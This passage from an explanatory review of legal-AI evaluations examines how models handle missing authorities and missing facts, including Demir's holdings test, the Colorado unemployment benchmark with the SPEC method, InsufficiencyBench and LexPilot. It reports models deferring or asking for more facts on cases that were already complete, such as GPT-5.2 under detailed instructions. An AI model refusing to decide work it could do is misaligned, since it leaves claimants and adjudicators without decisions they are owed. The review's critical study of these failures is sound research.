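| Qwen3-8B, untuned | Text | 21.8% | 58.1% | 16.6% |

Qwen3-8B, a small model that Demir used for a separate training experiment, has the fewest wrong picks in the table. It avoids them by answering "none" to most items, whether or not the correct holding is there, which makes it useless for the task. Llama 2 similarly avoided false dissents by denying that cases existed. One possible reason for Qwen3-8B's answers is that "none" was always the last option, and some models favour the last option.

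Training Qwen3-8B on the correct answers raised its rate of wrong picks from 21.8 to 38.1 per cent, but it also cut false abstentions from 58.1 to 7.2 per cent and raised overall accuracy from 43.6 to 74.9 per cent. Measuring only wrong picks would have made the training look harmful.

Jev had a low rate of wrong picks when the correct holding was missing, but overall it cited a wrong holding about as often as Gemini did, because it was worse at choosing among the holdings when the correct one was present. The comparison depends on how often the correct holding is missing, which Demir set at 31 per cent. If both models kept their error rates and the correct holding were missing in fewer than about a quarter of items, Jev would make more wrong citations than Gemini, as well as many more needless abstentions. Nobody knows the true share for legal research, and it surely varies with the search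 tool and the question.

Signal detection theory helps to explain the gap between Jev and Claude Haiku. Its d′ statistic measures how well a model distinguishes items where the correct authority is missing, and the answer is "none", from items where it is present. Jev's d′ is 1.16 and Haiku's is 1.06, so they are almost equally good at this, but Haiku needs much stronger evidence before it abstains. Under the theory's bell-curve assumptions, if a developer moved Haiku's cutoff until it wrongly abstained as often as Jev does, its wrong picks would fall from 81 to about 34 per cent. Gemini's d′ is 2.04, so it is better than both at telling the items apart.

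Demir attributes the contrast between most text models and Jev to training, which rewards text models for guessing and decision models for giving probabilities that match outcomes. This could well explain where the models set their cutoffs, but not why pplx-decider, also a decision model, picked a holding in more than half of the items where none was correct.

Ignorance of the law isn't the main cause either, at least for Gemini. It found the correct holding 88.2 per cent of the time on the standard test, so it should have been able to identify about 1,473 of the 1,670 holdings that Demir removed. It made 631 wrong picks after they were removed. Even if it got all of the other 197 items wrong, at least 434 wrong picks were on items that it could have answered correctly had the holding been there. Gemini was much better at picking the right holding when it was present than at avoiding a wrong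 pick when it was missing. The test can't show whether Gemini failed to notice the gap, which would be an omission, or noticed that nothing fitted well and chose the closest holding anyway.

Scores on the standard test do not show how often a model will pick a wrong authority when the correct one is missing. Gemini and pplx-decider scored almost the same on that test, at 88.2 and 88.1 per cent, but pplx-decider made about 50 per cent more wrong picks when the correct authority was missing.

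### Moving the threshold

Suppose a decision model assigns a probability of 0.40 to holding C, 0.35 to "none", and the rest to the other options. By default, it answers C. A user who would rather check more cases can treat the item as an abstention whenever the probability of "none" exceeds a threshold such as 0.30. Lowering the threshold reduces wrong picks but increases false abstentions.

Accepting more false abstentions to reduce wrong picks can be worthwhile. At its own setting, pplx-decider abstained falsely on 1.8 per cent of the items with a correct holding. With a threshold that raised this to 4.2 per cent, matching Gemini's rate, its wrong picks fell from 56.5 to 42.3 per cent. That is about 237 fewer wrong picks and about 87 more false abstentions.

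The trade-off depends on how well the probabilities separate items with a correct holding from items without one. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen item without a correct holding gets a higher probability of "none" than a randomly chosen item with one. Guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.887 for pplx-decider, 0.856 for d1-ultra, 0.784 for Jev and 0.726 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Jev abstained most readily of the four, but pplx-decider and d1-ultra were better at separating the two kinds of item.

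A threshold is easier to choose when the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.80 are correct. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and the share of its answers that are correct. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which compares models as judges of other models' answers, reports a calibration error of 0.019 for Jev, the lowest of any judge. Jev's error on Demir's items was 0.056, so a firm would have to check the probabilities on its own kind of question before relying on them.

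Text models can also state their confidence, but the number may be misleading. In a pilot on 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for an answer and its confidence from 0 to 100. Its confidence in its wrong picks averaged 91, and its calibration error was 0.29, against 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. Still, rejecting every answer with a confidence below 90 reduced wrong picks about as much as checking with a decision model did, although finding that cutoff required items with known answers.

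### A second opinion

Asking two models can also reduce wrong citations. In Demir's agreement gate, the user accepts an answer only if a text model and a decision model choose the same option, and otherwise sends the item to a person. Demir reports results on 3,720 items that he had not used to tune any of his policies. The percentages are shares of all 3,720 items, so they are not comparable with the wrong-pick rates above.

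Gemini alone cited a wrong holding on 18.4 per cent of the items. Requiring pplx-decider to agree reduced this to 9.4 per cent and added about 1 per cent to the price. However, needless reviews, in which a person has to look at an item although the correct holding was on the list, rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. With the same check, the text model GLM 5.3 Flash cited a wrong holding on 12.8 per cent of the items, less often than Gemini alone and at about a ninth of the cost.

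Demir says that the gate kept nearly all the correct answers, since their share fell only from 78.5 to 78.0 per cent. However, he counts an item with no correct holding as correct when the gate sends it to a person, even though the lawyer still has to find an authority for it. If the 3,720 items have the same mix as the full test, Gemini alone leaves a person with about 22 items in every 100, and Gemini with the gate leaves at least 34. Most of the extra work is worthwhile if it prevents a wrong citation, but a firm that planned for 12.7 reviews per 100 items would be badly understaffed.

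### What a wrong citation costs

To compare such policies, Demir scores each one by

k × wrong citations + needless reviews

where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. A lower score is better. The table applies the rule to his figures per 100 items, and adds a program that sends everything to a person.

| Policy | Wrong citations | Needless reviews | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Score, k = 10 |
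|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
| Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 |

The gate outperforms Gemini alone once k exceeds about 1.1, so a lawyer only has to consider a wrong citation slightly worse than a needless review to prefer the gate. But Gemini alone does worse than the program that always abstains once k exceeds about 3.6, and the gate does too once k exceeds about 6. This fits Demir's finding that at k = 10 the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to review, which cuts wrong citations to about 2 per cent or less. Lawyers who consider a wrong citation ten times worse than a needless review would get rather little help from these models on this task.

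Demir does not derive a cutoff for individual answers from his rule, but one follows from the same reasoning as Kalai and colleagues' penalty if we simplify the problem. Assume that either the model's preferred holding is correct, with probability p, or none of them is. Citing it has an expected cost of k × (1 − p). Abstaining has an expected cost of p, because the review is needless only if the holding was correct. The model should therefore cite the holding only when

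k × (1 − p) < p, which means p > k/(1 + k)

For k = 1, 5 and 10, the cutoffs are 0.50, 0.83 and 0.91. A holding with a probability of 0.86 is good enough to cite at k = 5 but not at k = 10. With real items the cutoff is slightly lower, since one of the other listed holdings may be correct, which makes abstaining a worse option.

The cutoff is only as reliable as the probability it is applied to. GPT-6 Luna's confidence in its wrong picks averaged 91 out of 100, which would have been about enough to pass the cutoff even at k = 10.

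The value of k is also a guess. Demir chose 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations and knows of no empirical estimate for legal research. He argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should choose it, rather than the vendor. This seems right, though a person without a lawyer may struggle to choose a sensible value.

Telling a text model the value of k doesn't work reliably. In the experiments of *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost every question as the stated penalty for errors rose, even when abstaining on most of them would have scored better. Models can also abstain too often. In an experiment in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of items although its instructions set a threshold of only 10 per cent.

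Training has a stronger effect than instructions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models trained with a deduction for errors became more or less cautious depending on the size of the deduction. In its experiments, using a separate model for each level of risk works better for now than using one model that adjusts to a stated penalty. A lawyer who wants a particular k should therefore apply the cutoff to the model's probabilities afterwards.

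### Arguments from cases with nothing in common

Choosing from a list is simpler than writing an argument, where a model can find something to say about almost any precedent. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) had eight models write arguments from precedents, some of which gave no basis for an argument. (This Zhang is not the first author of *DLawBench*.) The experiment also measured what the models left out, so it is one of the few that cover both overcompliance and omission.

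The task is a three-ply argument in a trade secret dispute. The plaintiff cites an earlier case that resembles the current one, the defendant explains why that case is different and cites another, and the plaintiff replies. The researchers described each case as a list of factors from a standard set of 26. For example, "agreed not to disclose" favours the plaintiff, and "disclosure in negotiations" favours the defendant.

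Each of three tests used 30 generated sets of cases, with a current case and two precedents in each set. In the first two tests, the current case shared factors with both precedents, but the second test presented the precedents in the opposite order. In the third test, the current case shared no factor with either precedent, and the correct response was to say so and stop. The instructions stated this rule at the top and marked it as important.

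Another model, GPT-4.1, listed the factors that each argument attributed to each case. The researchers then calculated three scores:

- Faithfulness is 1 minus the number of invented factors divided by the number of factors in the three cases. A factor counts as invented if the argument assigns it to a case that doesn't have it.
- Factor use is the number of factors that the argument assigns to the right case, divided by the number of factors in the three cases.
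- The abstention ratio is the share of the 30 impossible sets on which the model stopped as instructed.

Suppose the three cases contain 20 factors in total. An argument that mentions 14 of them correctly and invents 1 has a faithfulness of 95 per cent and a factor use of 70 per cent. The 6 factors it leaves out are omissions. These are the results for five of the models, with faithfulness and factor use from the first test.

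| Model | Faithfulness | Factor use | Abstained when no argument was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 85.2% | 26 of 30 |
| Llama-3-70B | 96.4% | 77.5% | 1 of 30 |
| QwQ-32B | 91.7% | 61.4% | 17 of 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 97.0% | 54.0% | 15 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 42.5% | 0 of 30 |

Models that avoided one failure did not always avoid the other. Llama-3-70B used more than three-quarters of the factors but stopped in only 1 of the 30 sets where it should have. Llama-4-Maverick stopped in 15 of 30 but left out nearly half of the factors when it did have an argument to make. With 30 sets per test, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between 1 and 15 is too large to be due to chance.

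The factor-use score also guards against the problem with Qwen3-8B, because a model that replied "no common factor" to everything would have a perfect abstention ratio but score zero for factor use in the first test.

The faithfulness score is flawed because it divides the number of invented factors by the number available rather than the number the model mentioned. A model that writes little has fewer chances to invent something. GPT-4o-mini appears slightly more faithful than Llama-3-70B because it omits more, but about 6.7 per cent of the factors it mentioned were invented, compared with about 4.5 per cent for Llama-3-70B.

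Leaving out factors is harder to defend here than in a real brief, where good advocates omit weak points. The argument has to cover both sides, and the sample answer in the instructions mentions all 17 factors in its three cases. Llama-3-8B, for example, failed to mention that in both the current case and the precedent, the defendant had brought tools from a former employer, a similarity that would have helped the plaintiff.

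When models argued without a basis, the facts they used were mostly true. GPT-4o-mini never abstained on the impossible sets, yet its faithfulness there was 88.4 per cent. In one of its rare failures, GPT-4o listed factors that were in the current case and favoured the plaintiff, but had no precedent to connect them to. That argument would have passed a check for invented facts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases had no factor in common, then wrongly claimed that they shared two.

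Zhang and colleagues ran the models in May 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Lists of factors are also much tidier than real judgments, where a model has to find the factors before comparing them.

### Larger models and other kinds of absence

All six text models in Demir's main comparison are small or inexpensive. He ran them at the lowest reasoning setting above none, where they had one, and required them to reply with only an option. More capable models might do better if allowed to reason more, but an experiment outside law suggests they would still make some wrong picks.

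Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions, let the models reason step by step, and told them to abstain if no option was valid. They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly every time with the right option present, so lack of knowledge does not explain the errors. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2 per cent of these questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4 per cent.

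The wording of the instruction made a large difference. When the correct answer was missing, Gemini-3.0-Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2 per cent of questions if its instructions only stated the penalty, and on 9.1 per cent if they also mentioned that there might be no valid option. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points had almost no effect. Demir included "none" among the options, but the instruction still asked which holding the court gave. A plainer warning might have reduced wrong picks there too, but it would probably also have increased false abstentions.

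Kim and Jung's main results do not include a false-abstention rate, which makes the ranking hard to trust. Qwen3-8B beat GPT-5, picking a wrong option on 8.6 per cent of the questions it could solve. It may have judged the options well, or it may have tended to abstain, as the untuned version did in Demir's test.

Authority can also be missing because a tool retrieves one provision but not another that it depends on. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) has 3,395 questions of this kind, built from Korean fire-safety rules. In one, a decree requires comparing the openings on a floor with its floor area, which a separate building decree defines. The models received either both texts or only the first. When they received only the first, the correct answer was "cannot be determined".

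When the second of the two texts was missing, GPT-4o abstained 72.1 per cent of the time and Qwen3-32B 54.4 per cent, although Qwen3-32B was slightly more accurate when given both. Further training on legal documents made two Qwen models better at answering with both texts but worse at abstaining without the second. Specialising a model for law could therefore raise its accuracy while making it more likely to answer without the necessary provision.

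Some of these failures to abstain may have been harmless. GPT-4o answered 66.6 per cent of the questions correctly with no documents, so it may have correctly supplied the missing definition from memory. Chae and colleagues count such answers as errors, which makes sense for a tool that has to show its source but exaggerates how often a user would be given the wrong law.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, use missing passages to improve the models that score answers during training. They took 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and removed the passage that answers each one, along with the rest of its topic, so that no neighbouring passage could reveal the answer. The scoring model should prefer an abstention when the passage is missing and an attempted answer when it is present. The second preference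 discourages abstaining on every question.

Decision models may also perform worse on real legal research than on CaseHOLD, which supplies only a short excerpt. In *AbductionBench* (2026), Jev chose the right explanation 88.0 per cent of the time for short everyday events but only 36.0 per cent for long detective cases with many clues. Checking whether a 40-page judgment supports a proposition is probably more like the detective cases.

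Finally, an authority can fit the passage perfectly and still be unusable because, as Demir notes, it may have been overruled or may come from the wrong jurisdiction. If the tenant's lawyer finds a decision from another state that voids a 30-day notice on identical facts, nothing in its wording will suggest that "none" is the right answer. To reject it, a model has to know which courts' decisions bind the court hearing the tenant's case.

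## Experiments in which a decisive fact is missing

Even a model that knows all the relevant law can't advise a tenant without the facts of her case. If she asks whether she can still object to a notice but doesn't say when it arrived, the reply "Yes, you are in time" is overcompliance. It is also an omission, because it leaves out that the date matters. A premature answer usually contains both failures when a decisive fact is missing. The exception is a conditional answer, such as "Yes, if it arrived in the last 10 days", which mentions the missing fact.

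A model that declines to answer avoids overcompliance, but it may still have overlooked the missing fact. If that fact is a date, for example, the model might ask for a copy of the lease and never mention the date. A good test therefore records which fact the model asks for.

### A pay cut in Colorado

American states pay unemployment insurance to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment to build a test based on claims for this insurance. The department gave them access to its internal training guidance for adjudicators, the officials who decide claims. The guidance lists the facts an adjudicator must establish for each kind of claim.

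The test has 250 questions. In 111 of them, the facts are complete and the correct answer is a decision, usually that the claimant is eligible or ineligible. In the other 139, the researchers withheld between one and four decisive facts, so the correct answer is "inconclusive".

In one example, a worker quit on 15 May, within a week of a cut in hourly pay from $35 to $25. The employer said the cut was permanent and blamed the budget. The local rate for the job is $32 to $38. Under Colorado law, the cut must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected to it and not accepted the new terms. Under the guidance, adjudicators deciding whether a cut was unreasonable should consider whether it affected one worker or everyone in the same class, the state of the economy, the employer's finances, and whether similar workers accepted it.

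The worker lost 29 per cent of the hourly rate and ended up $7 below the bottom of the local range, which supports approving the claim. But the account omits whether the worker objected and whether colleagues took the same cut. Under the researchers' rules, the omission of a factor that the law requires is a gap, so the claim is inconclusive. The worker quit within a week, which arguably shows rejection of the new terms, but not that the worker ever raised an objection with the employer.

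The researchers' other example needs less judgment. A worker lost a job for using a controlled substance at work without a prescription, and the statute sets five requirements. Models reached the right decision when the question covered all five, but standard models still issued a decision when the researchers left one out.

### Deciding too early

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from documents the user uploads. For each question, all four received the same Colorado statutes, regulations and official guidance. With a short standard instruction, they recognised an average of 15 per cent of the inconclusive cases. They scored between 42 and 54 per cent overall, while always answering "inconclusive" would have scored 56 per cent.

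The models were more likely to notice a gap when more facts were missing. GPT-5.2 deferred on 70 per cent of the cases that lacked four facts, while Claude Sonnet and NotebookLM deferred on only 7 per cent of those that lacked one. This is worrying because a claim that lacks one fact looks almost complete, so a busy official is also likely to miss the gap.

Claude Sonnet answered "ineligible" in 94 of the 139 inconclusive cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Yes-bias does not explain these results. The model may have assumed, for example, that there was no objection because the account didn't mention one. Courts sometimes reason this way at the end of a case, when the party with the burden of proof has failed to meet it, but an adjudicator with a new claim can still phone the worker and ask.

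A wrong denial leaves an unemployed person without income, and a wrong approval creates a debt that the state may later try to recover. Afane and colleagues cite Michigan, where an automated system that predates these models had falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud by 2015. Many of them had wages or tax refunds seized before the errors were discovered.

The 15 per cent partly reflects the wording of the standard instruction, which told the models to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph" and did not mention that a case could be inconclusive. This discouraged the right answer, as "Provide the year only" did in the test of false overrulings. Officials may well write instructions like this, so the result is realistic. But the models may be able to detect a missing fact much more often than they report one by default.

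### How better instructions overcorrected

The researchers then told the models, in much more detailed instructions, to answer "inconclusive" and name the missing facts when critical information was absent, to assume nothing the question did not state, and to check every statutory requirement, deadline and threshold. The table shows the share of correct answers. Afane and colleagues report no result for NotebookLM with the detailed instructions.

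| Model | Complete cases, standard | Inconclusive cases, standard | Complete cases, detailed | Inconclusive cases, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

GPT-5.2 overcorrected, getting about 83 more of the inconclusive cases right but about 19 fewer of the complete ones. This is a net improvement unless withholding a clear decision is more than about 4.4 times as harmful as deciding prematurely. Needless deferrals still do harm. Fact-finding was the bottleneck in state systems when claims surged during the pandemic, and a model that defers on clear claims adds to the cases waiting for it.

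Claude Sonnet improved on both kinds of case, so a model can get better at deferring without getting worse at deciding clear cases. It still decided more than half of the inconclusive cases.

The researchers also combined GPT-5.2 and the detailed instructions with five well-known techniques for improving a model's reasoning. Chain-of-thought has the model work step by step, and tree-of-thoughts has it explore several lines of reasoning. Self-consistency takes the consensus of several attempts. Reflexion has the model criticise and revise its own answer, and multi-agent debate has several copies of the model argue with each other. In a second round, the researchers added explicit instructions to look for gaps.

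| Technique, with GPT-5.2 | Complete cases | Inconclusive cases | Complete cases, told to look for gaps | Inconclusive cases, told to look for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 87% | 57% | 74% | 87% |
| Tree-of-thoughts | 81% | 64% | 53% | 96% |
| Self-consistency | 85% | 58% | 72% | 84% |
| Reflexion | 84% | 56% | 50% | 91% |
| Multi-agent debate | 76% | 49% | 50% | 87% |

The first round was an improvement only over the standard instruction, and Afane and colleagues call it marginal. With the detailed instructions alone, GPT-5.2 had recognised 90 per cent of the inconclusive cases. Adding any of the five techniques reduced this to between 49 and 64 per cent, while performance on complete cases improved. More elaborate reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to decide, which fits AbstentionBench's finding that training in step-by-step reasoning can make models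 less likely to abstain.

The instruction to look for gaps then led the model to make the opposite error. With tree-of-thoughts, it caught nearly every inconclusive case but got only about half of the clear ones right. None of these ten combinations reached 80 per cent on both kinds of case.

### How SPEC works

Afane and colleagues' own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), requires the model to check whether it has enough facts before it decides. It divides the work among several agents, which are separate runs of the same language model with different instructions.

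1. A planning step reads the question and writes instructions for the later steps. A search step copies the relevant statutes, guidance and case law word for word, without drawing conclusions.
2. The first agent turns this material into a checklist of statutory requirements, considerations from the guidance and principles from case law.
3. The second agent extracts the facts from the question and compares them with the checklist. It marks each item as satisfied, quoting the passage that satisfies it, or as unaddressed. It then decides whether each unaddressed item is critical or irrelevant to this claim.
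4. The third agent reviews the work of the other two and can overrule them. It may find that a fact which seemed to be missing follows from something the claimant said, or that a quoted passage doesn't satisfy the law.
5. If no critical gap remains, SPEC decides the claim. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts that the adjudicator needs to find.

The researchers express the rule with three sets. R contains the requirements, F contains the facts, and the gaps are

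G = {r in R : the facts in F do not satisfy r}

SPEC should decide only if G is empty. In practice, only critical gaps count, because the guidance lists many considerations that don't apply to every claim, and SPEC would almost never decide if every gap counted.

In the pay-cut case, the checklist would include whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected. The second agent could quote the two pay rates and the local range, but it would find nothing about an objection or colleagues' pay. It could dismiss the guidance on lost overtime as irrelevant. If the third agent agreed, the adjudicator would get two questions to ask instead of a decision.

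Other rules prevent excessive caution. SPEC accepts what the question states unless another statement contradicts it, so it doesn't ask the worker to prove that the pay was $35. If the worker and the employer disagree about a decisive fact, SPEC treats the conflict as a gap.

Legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s worked in a similar way. They represented a statute as a decision tree and stopped when a fact was missing, but specialists had to translate every provision by hand. SPEC uses a language model for that translation. The separate review also has a parallel outside law. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a method that asks a model several times what a text lacks, forms a consensus from the answers, and checks it against the text. Such a check can filter out gaps that the model reported by mistake.

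### What the 89 per cent depends on

Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC got 89 per cent of the complete cases and 89 per cent of the inconclusive cases right. On each kind of case, it was within about a percentage point of the best result from the other methods, excluding those that deferred so often that they failed on many clear claims.

Much of the gain came from the checklist. When the researchers had a single agent write the checklist, compare the facts and review the result, it recognised 75 per cent of the inconclusive cases, compared with 44 per cent for Claude Sonnet with the detailed instructions. Dividing the work among three agents raised this to 89 per cent. The researchers consider the third agent the most important, because merging its review with the second agent's work reduced the score to 70 per cent. This is thin evidence, since the single agent also had no independent reviewer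 and did slightly better. Replacing the tailored instructions with fixed ones reduced the score from 89 to 83 per cent.

The balance between the two kinds of case also depends on the underlying model. SPEC decided more readily with Gemini 3 and deferred more readily with GPT-5.2, so an agency that changed models would have to test SPEC again. With this number of cases, each 89 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. The researchers don't mention holding back any questions while designing SPEC, so it might do somewhat worse on new ones. They acknowledge that it costs more to run than a single prompt but don't say how much.

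Real claims also have a different mix of cases. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which adjudicators sought more facts in 87 per cent of claims, and they infer that SPEC's advantage would probably be larger in practice. Their own figures support this for the standard instruction but not for the more cautious methods.

| Method | Accuracy on the test (56% inconclusive) | Accuracy if 87% were inconclusive |
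|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard instruction | 42% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed instructions | 80% | 87% |
| Tree-of-thoughts, told to look for gaps | 77% | 90% |
| Always "inconclusive" | 56% | 87% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% |

When 87 per cent of claims are inconclusive, SPEC's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinks from 9 points to about 2, and SPEC falls behind the tree-of-thoughts method, which fails on almost half of the clear cases. Overall accuracy is a poor guide with this mix of claims because a program that called every claim inconclusive would score nearly as well.

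A more useful figure is the share of SPEC's decisions that would be premature. Out of 1,000 claims, 870 would lack a fact, and SPEC would decide about 96 of these anyway. It could properly decide at most the 130 complete claims, so at least 42 per cent of its decisions would be premature. Adjudicators may sometimes seek facts they could do without, so 87 per cent probably overstates the share of claims with a decisive gap. Even so, an agency would be unwise to let SPEC's decisions take effect without review.

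SPEC might be more valuable for its lists of missing facts, which an adjudicator could use to decide what to ask. But the published accuracy measures only whether the system answered "inconclusive". A system that gave that answer in the pay-cut case but listed the employer's tax returns as the missing fact would have scored the same as one that listed the objection.

### Naming what is missing

*InsufficiencyBench* (Vincent, Calloway and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures whether a model names the missing fact. It has 58 complete legal questions and 144 variants that lack something legally important. Practising attorneys annotated the questions, which cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions.

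The researchers distinguish eight kinds of missing element and three ways a gap can affect the answer, which they call switch, gating and fatal prerequisite. If these names have their natural meanings, the tenant's case could illustrate all three. The state she lives in would be a switch, because it determines which notice period applies. The date the notice arrived would be gating, because it determines whether she can still object. Having a tenancy would be a fatal prerequisite, because none of these rules protects her if she is only staying with a friend.

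None of the ten models tested scored above 0.46 on F2, the main measure for naming missing elements. The median recall was 0.44, so a typical model named fewer than half of the elements that attorneys considered missing.

Like F1, F2 combines recall with precision (here, the share of the elements named by the model that really were missing), but it gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

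F2 weights recall more heavily than precision. This makes sense for legal advice, where overlooking a 10-day limit usually does more harm than asking one unnecessary question, but it also means that long lists are penalized only lightly. Suppose a set of questions lacks 100 elements in total. If one hypothetical model names 500 elements, including all 100, and another names 50, all correct, both have an F2 of about 0.56.

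| Invented model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names 500 elements | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Names 50 elements | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The two models have the same F2, although the first asks four useless questions for every useful one and the second misses half of the gaps. Both would also have scored higher than every model in *InsufficiencyBench*.

The published figures also limit how high precision can have been, assuming that the researchers calculated F2 from overall precision and recall. At least five of the ten models had a recall of 0.44 or more. Since their F2 was no more than 0.46, their precision can have been at most about 0.56. A model that found 80 per cent of the missing elements could have had a precision of at most 0.17, so at least five out of six of the elements it named would have been unnecessary. The low scores therefore can't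 be due only to models overlooking gaps.

### Hedging and silent assumptions

Vincent and colleagues found that some models hedged indiscriminately, while others answered from assumptions they had invented and did not disclose. No model answered the complete questions directly while also identifying the gaps in the incomplete ones and qualifying its answers accordingly.

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a silent assumption from Chinese civil law. A farmer took a neighbour's sheep after her flock had eaten his crops. The police mediated, and both sides signed a document. Days later the neighbour took 500 bundles of his cornstalks, and the farmer asked Kimi-K2.5 whether he could sue her for 4,500 yuan. It replied that he "can absolutely sue her for the 4,500 RMB loss". The reply told him which papers to take to court but included no question about what the document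 said. If he had signed the cornstalks over to the neighbour in the settlement, he has no claim.

A model that hedges indiscriminately would have responded that the outcome depends on the evidence, the contract, local practice and the court, and that the farmer should consult a lawyer. All of this is true, but it would apply equally well if he had quoted the document in full, so it wouldn't show that the model had detected the missing information.

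A model that replied "It depends, and I need more facts" to everything would correctly flag all 144 incomplete questions in *InsufficiencyBench* but fail on the 58 complete ones, which serve the same purpose as the items with a correct holding in Demir's test. It would still get about 71 per cent of the 202 questions right, so an evaluator has to report the two groups separately. The strongest evidence that a model can tell complete questions from incomplete ones comes from pairs, when it answers the complete version and then asks for the one fact that the researchers removed from the other.

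Pairs of complete and incomplete questions can also reveal what a model silently assumed. If the tenant's complete question gives the date of the notice as three days ago, and the model answers "you are in time" both with and without that date, it has evidently assumed a recent date. The incomplete question alone would show only that the model answered too soon.

Hedging can also be useful. A preliminary study for *LexPilot* used a model to classify three other models' replies to consultations that lacked an essential detail.

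| Type of reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the information is inadequate | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Explains how the answer depends on the missing detail | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gives general advice and ignores the missing detail | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicts the verdict | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

The researchers emphasise how rarely the models admitted that they lacked information, but the second type of reply also addresses the missing fact. In one example, a worker was owed 4,380 yuan and it was unclear whether his employer was the boss or a foreman. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained who would owe the wages in each case. The worker could use that answer immediately, perhaps more easily than a bare request for details. Together, the first two rows account for 39 per cent of replies from GPT-5.4, 40.5 per cent from GLM-5 and 31.6 per cent from Kimi-K2.5.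 Most replies were still inadequate, but fewer than the first row alone suggests.

### Asking the right question

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without legal training often don't know which facts matter, so they can't be expected to supply them unprompted. *LexPilot* tested this with eight law students and eight students of other subjects. The students read about a real case for two minutes and then described it from memory, as if they were the plaintiff asking for advice. The law students left out at least one of the two key details in 21 per cent of their descriptions, and the other students did so in 44 per cent. Real clients know their own cases much better, but they may also leave out facts that embarrass them.

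For the main benchmark, the researchers built a complete and an incomplete consultation from each of 432 Chinese civil judgments. They told ten models to predict the verdict if the facts were sufficient and otherwise to ask for the missing details. Claude Opus 5 was best at telling the two kinds of consultation apart, with a macro-F1 of 0.72, where random guessing would give about 0.50. Most models were more accurate on the incomplete consultations than on the complete ones, which means they tended to ask for more when they already had enough. In the preliminary study, which did not include this instruction, the main problem was premature answers. The two studies used different models, so the instruction may not fully explain the change, but it resembles GPT-5.2's overcorrection in Colorado.

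Recognising that a fact is missing and asking about it are partly separate skills. The legal model LegalOne-8B was better at recognising incomplete consultations than all five general open-weight (downloadable) models tested. When the researchers required every model to ask a question, it did worse than four of those five. Claude Opus 5 did best, but even with two attempts it asked no suitable question in 26 per cent of the consultations.

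The researchers prepared conversations in which the model's question brought out the decisive fact, and others in which its question brought out something else. The model then predicted whether the court would support each claim fully, partly or not at all. The scores measure how closely these predictions agreed with the real verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

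| Model | No question | Question that missed the decisive fact | Question that found it | Complete consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.386 | 0.557 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.373 | 0.532 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.488 | 0.592 |

All three models predicted verdicts less accurately after a question that missed the decisive fact than after no question. Irrelevant answers may have distracted them, or they may have treated the extra conversation as sufficient information. Since the researchers constructed the conversations in advance, the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, an evaluator shouldn't give a model credit just for asking a question. If the tenant's assistant asks about her deposit and the condition of the flat, she may trust its final answer more, although it still doesn't have the date the notice arrived.

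### Official guidance and open advice

SPEC reached 89 per cent on a task where it had to recognise that something was missing. The models in *InsufficiencyBench*, whose best F2 was 0.46, had to name the missing elements and lost marks for naming others. Because the tasks differ, the gap between the two scores doesn't show how much SPEC would help the public.

The tasks also differ in the legal knowledge they require. A Colorado adjudicator applies one state's law to one kind of benefit, and the official guidance lists the facts to establish. A member of the public can ask about anything, under any state's law, and may not think to mention the state. No single guide covers such questions, so the model has to identify the legal problem and the facts that would decide it before it can check whether any are missing. This task, called issue spotting, is harder than comparing a claim with a list.

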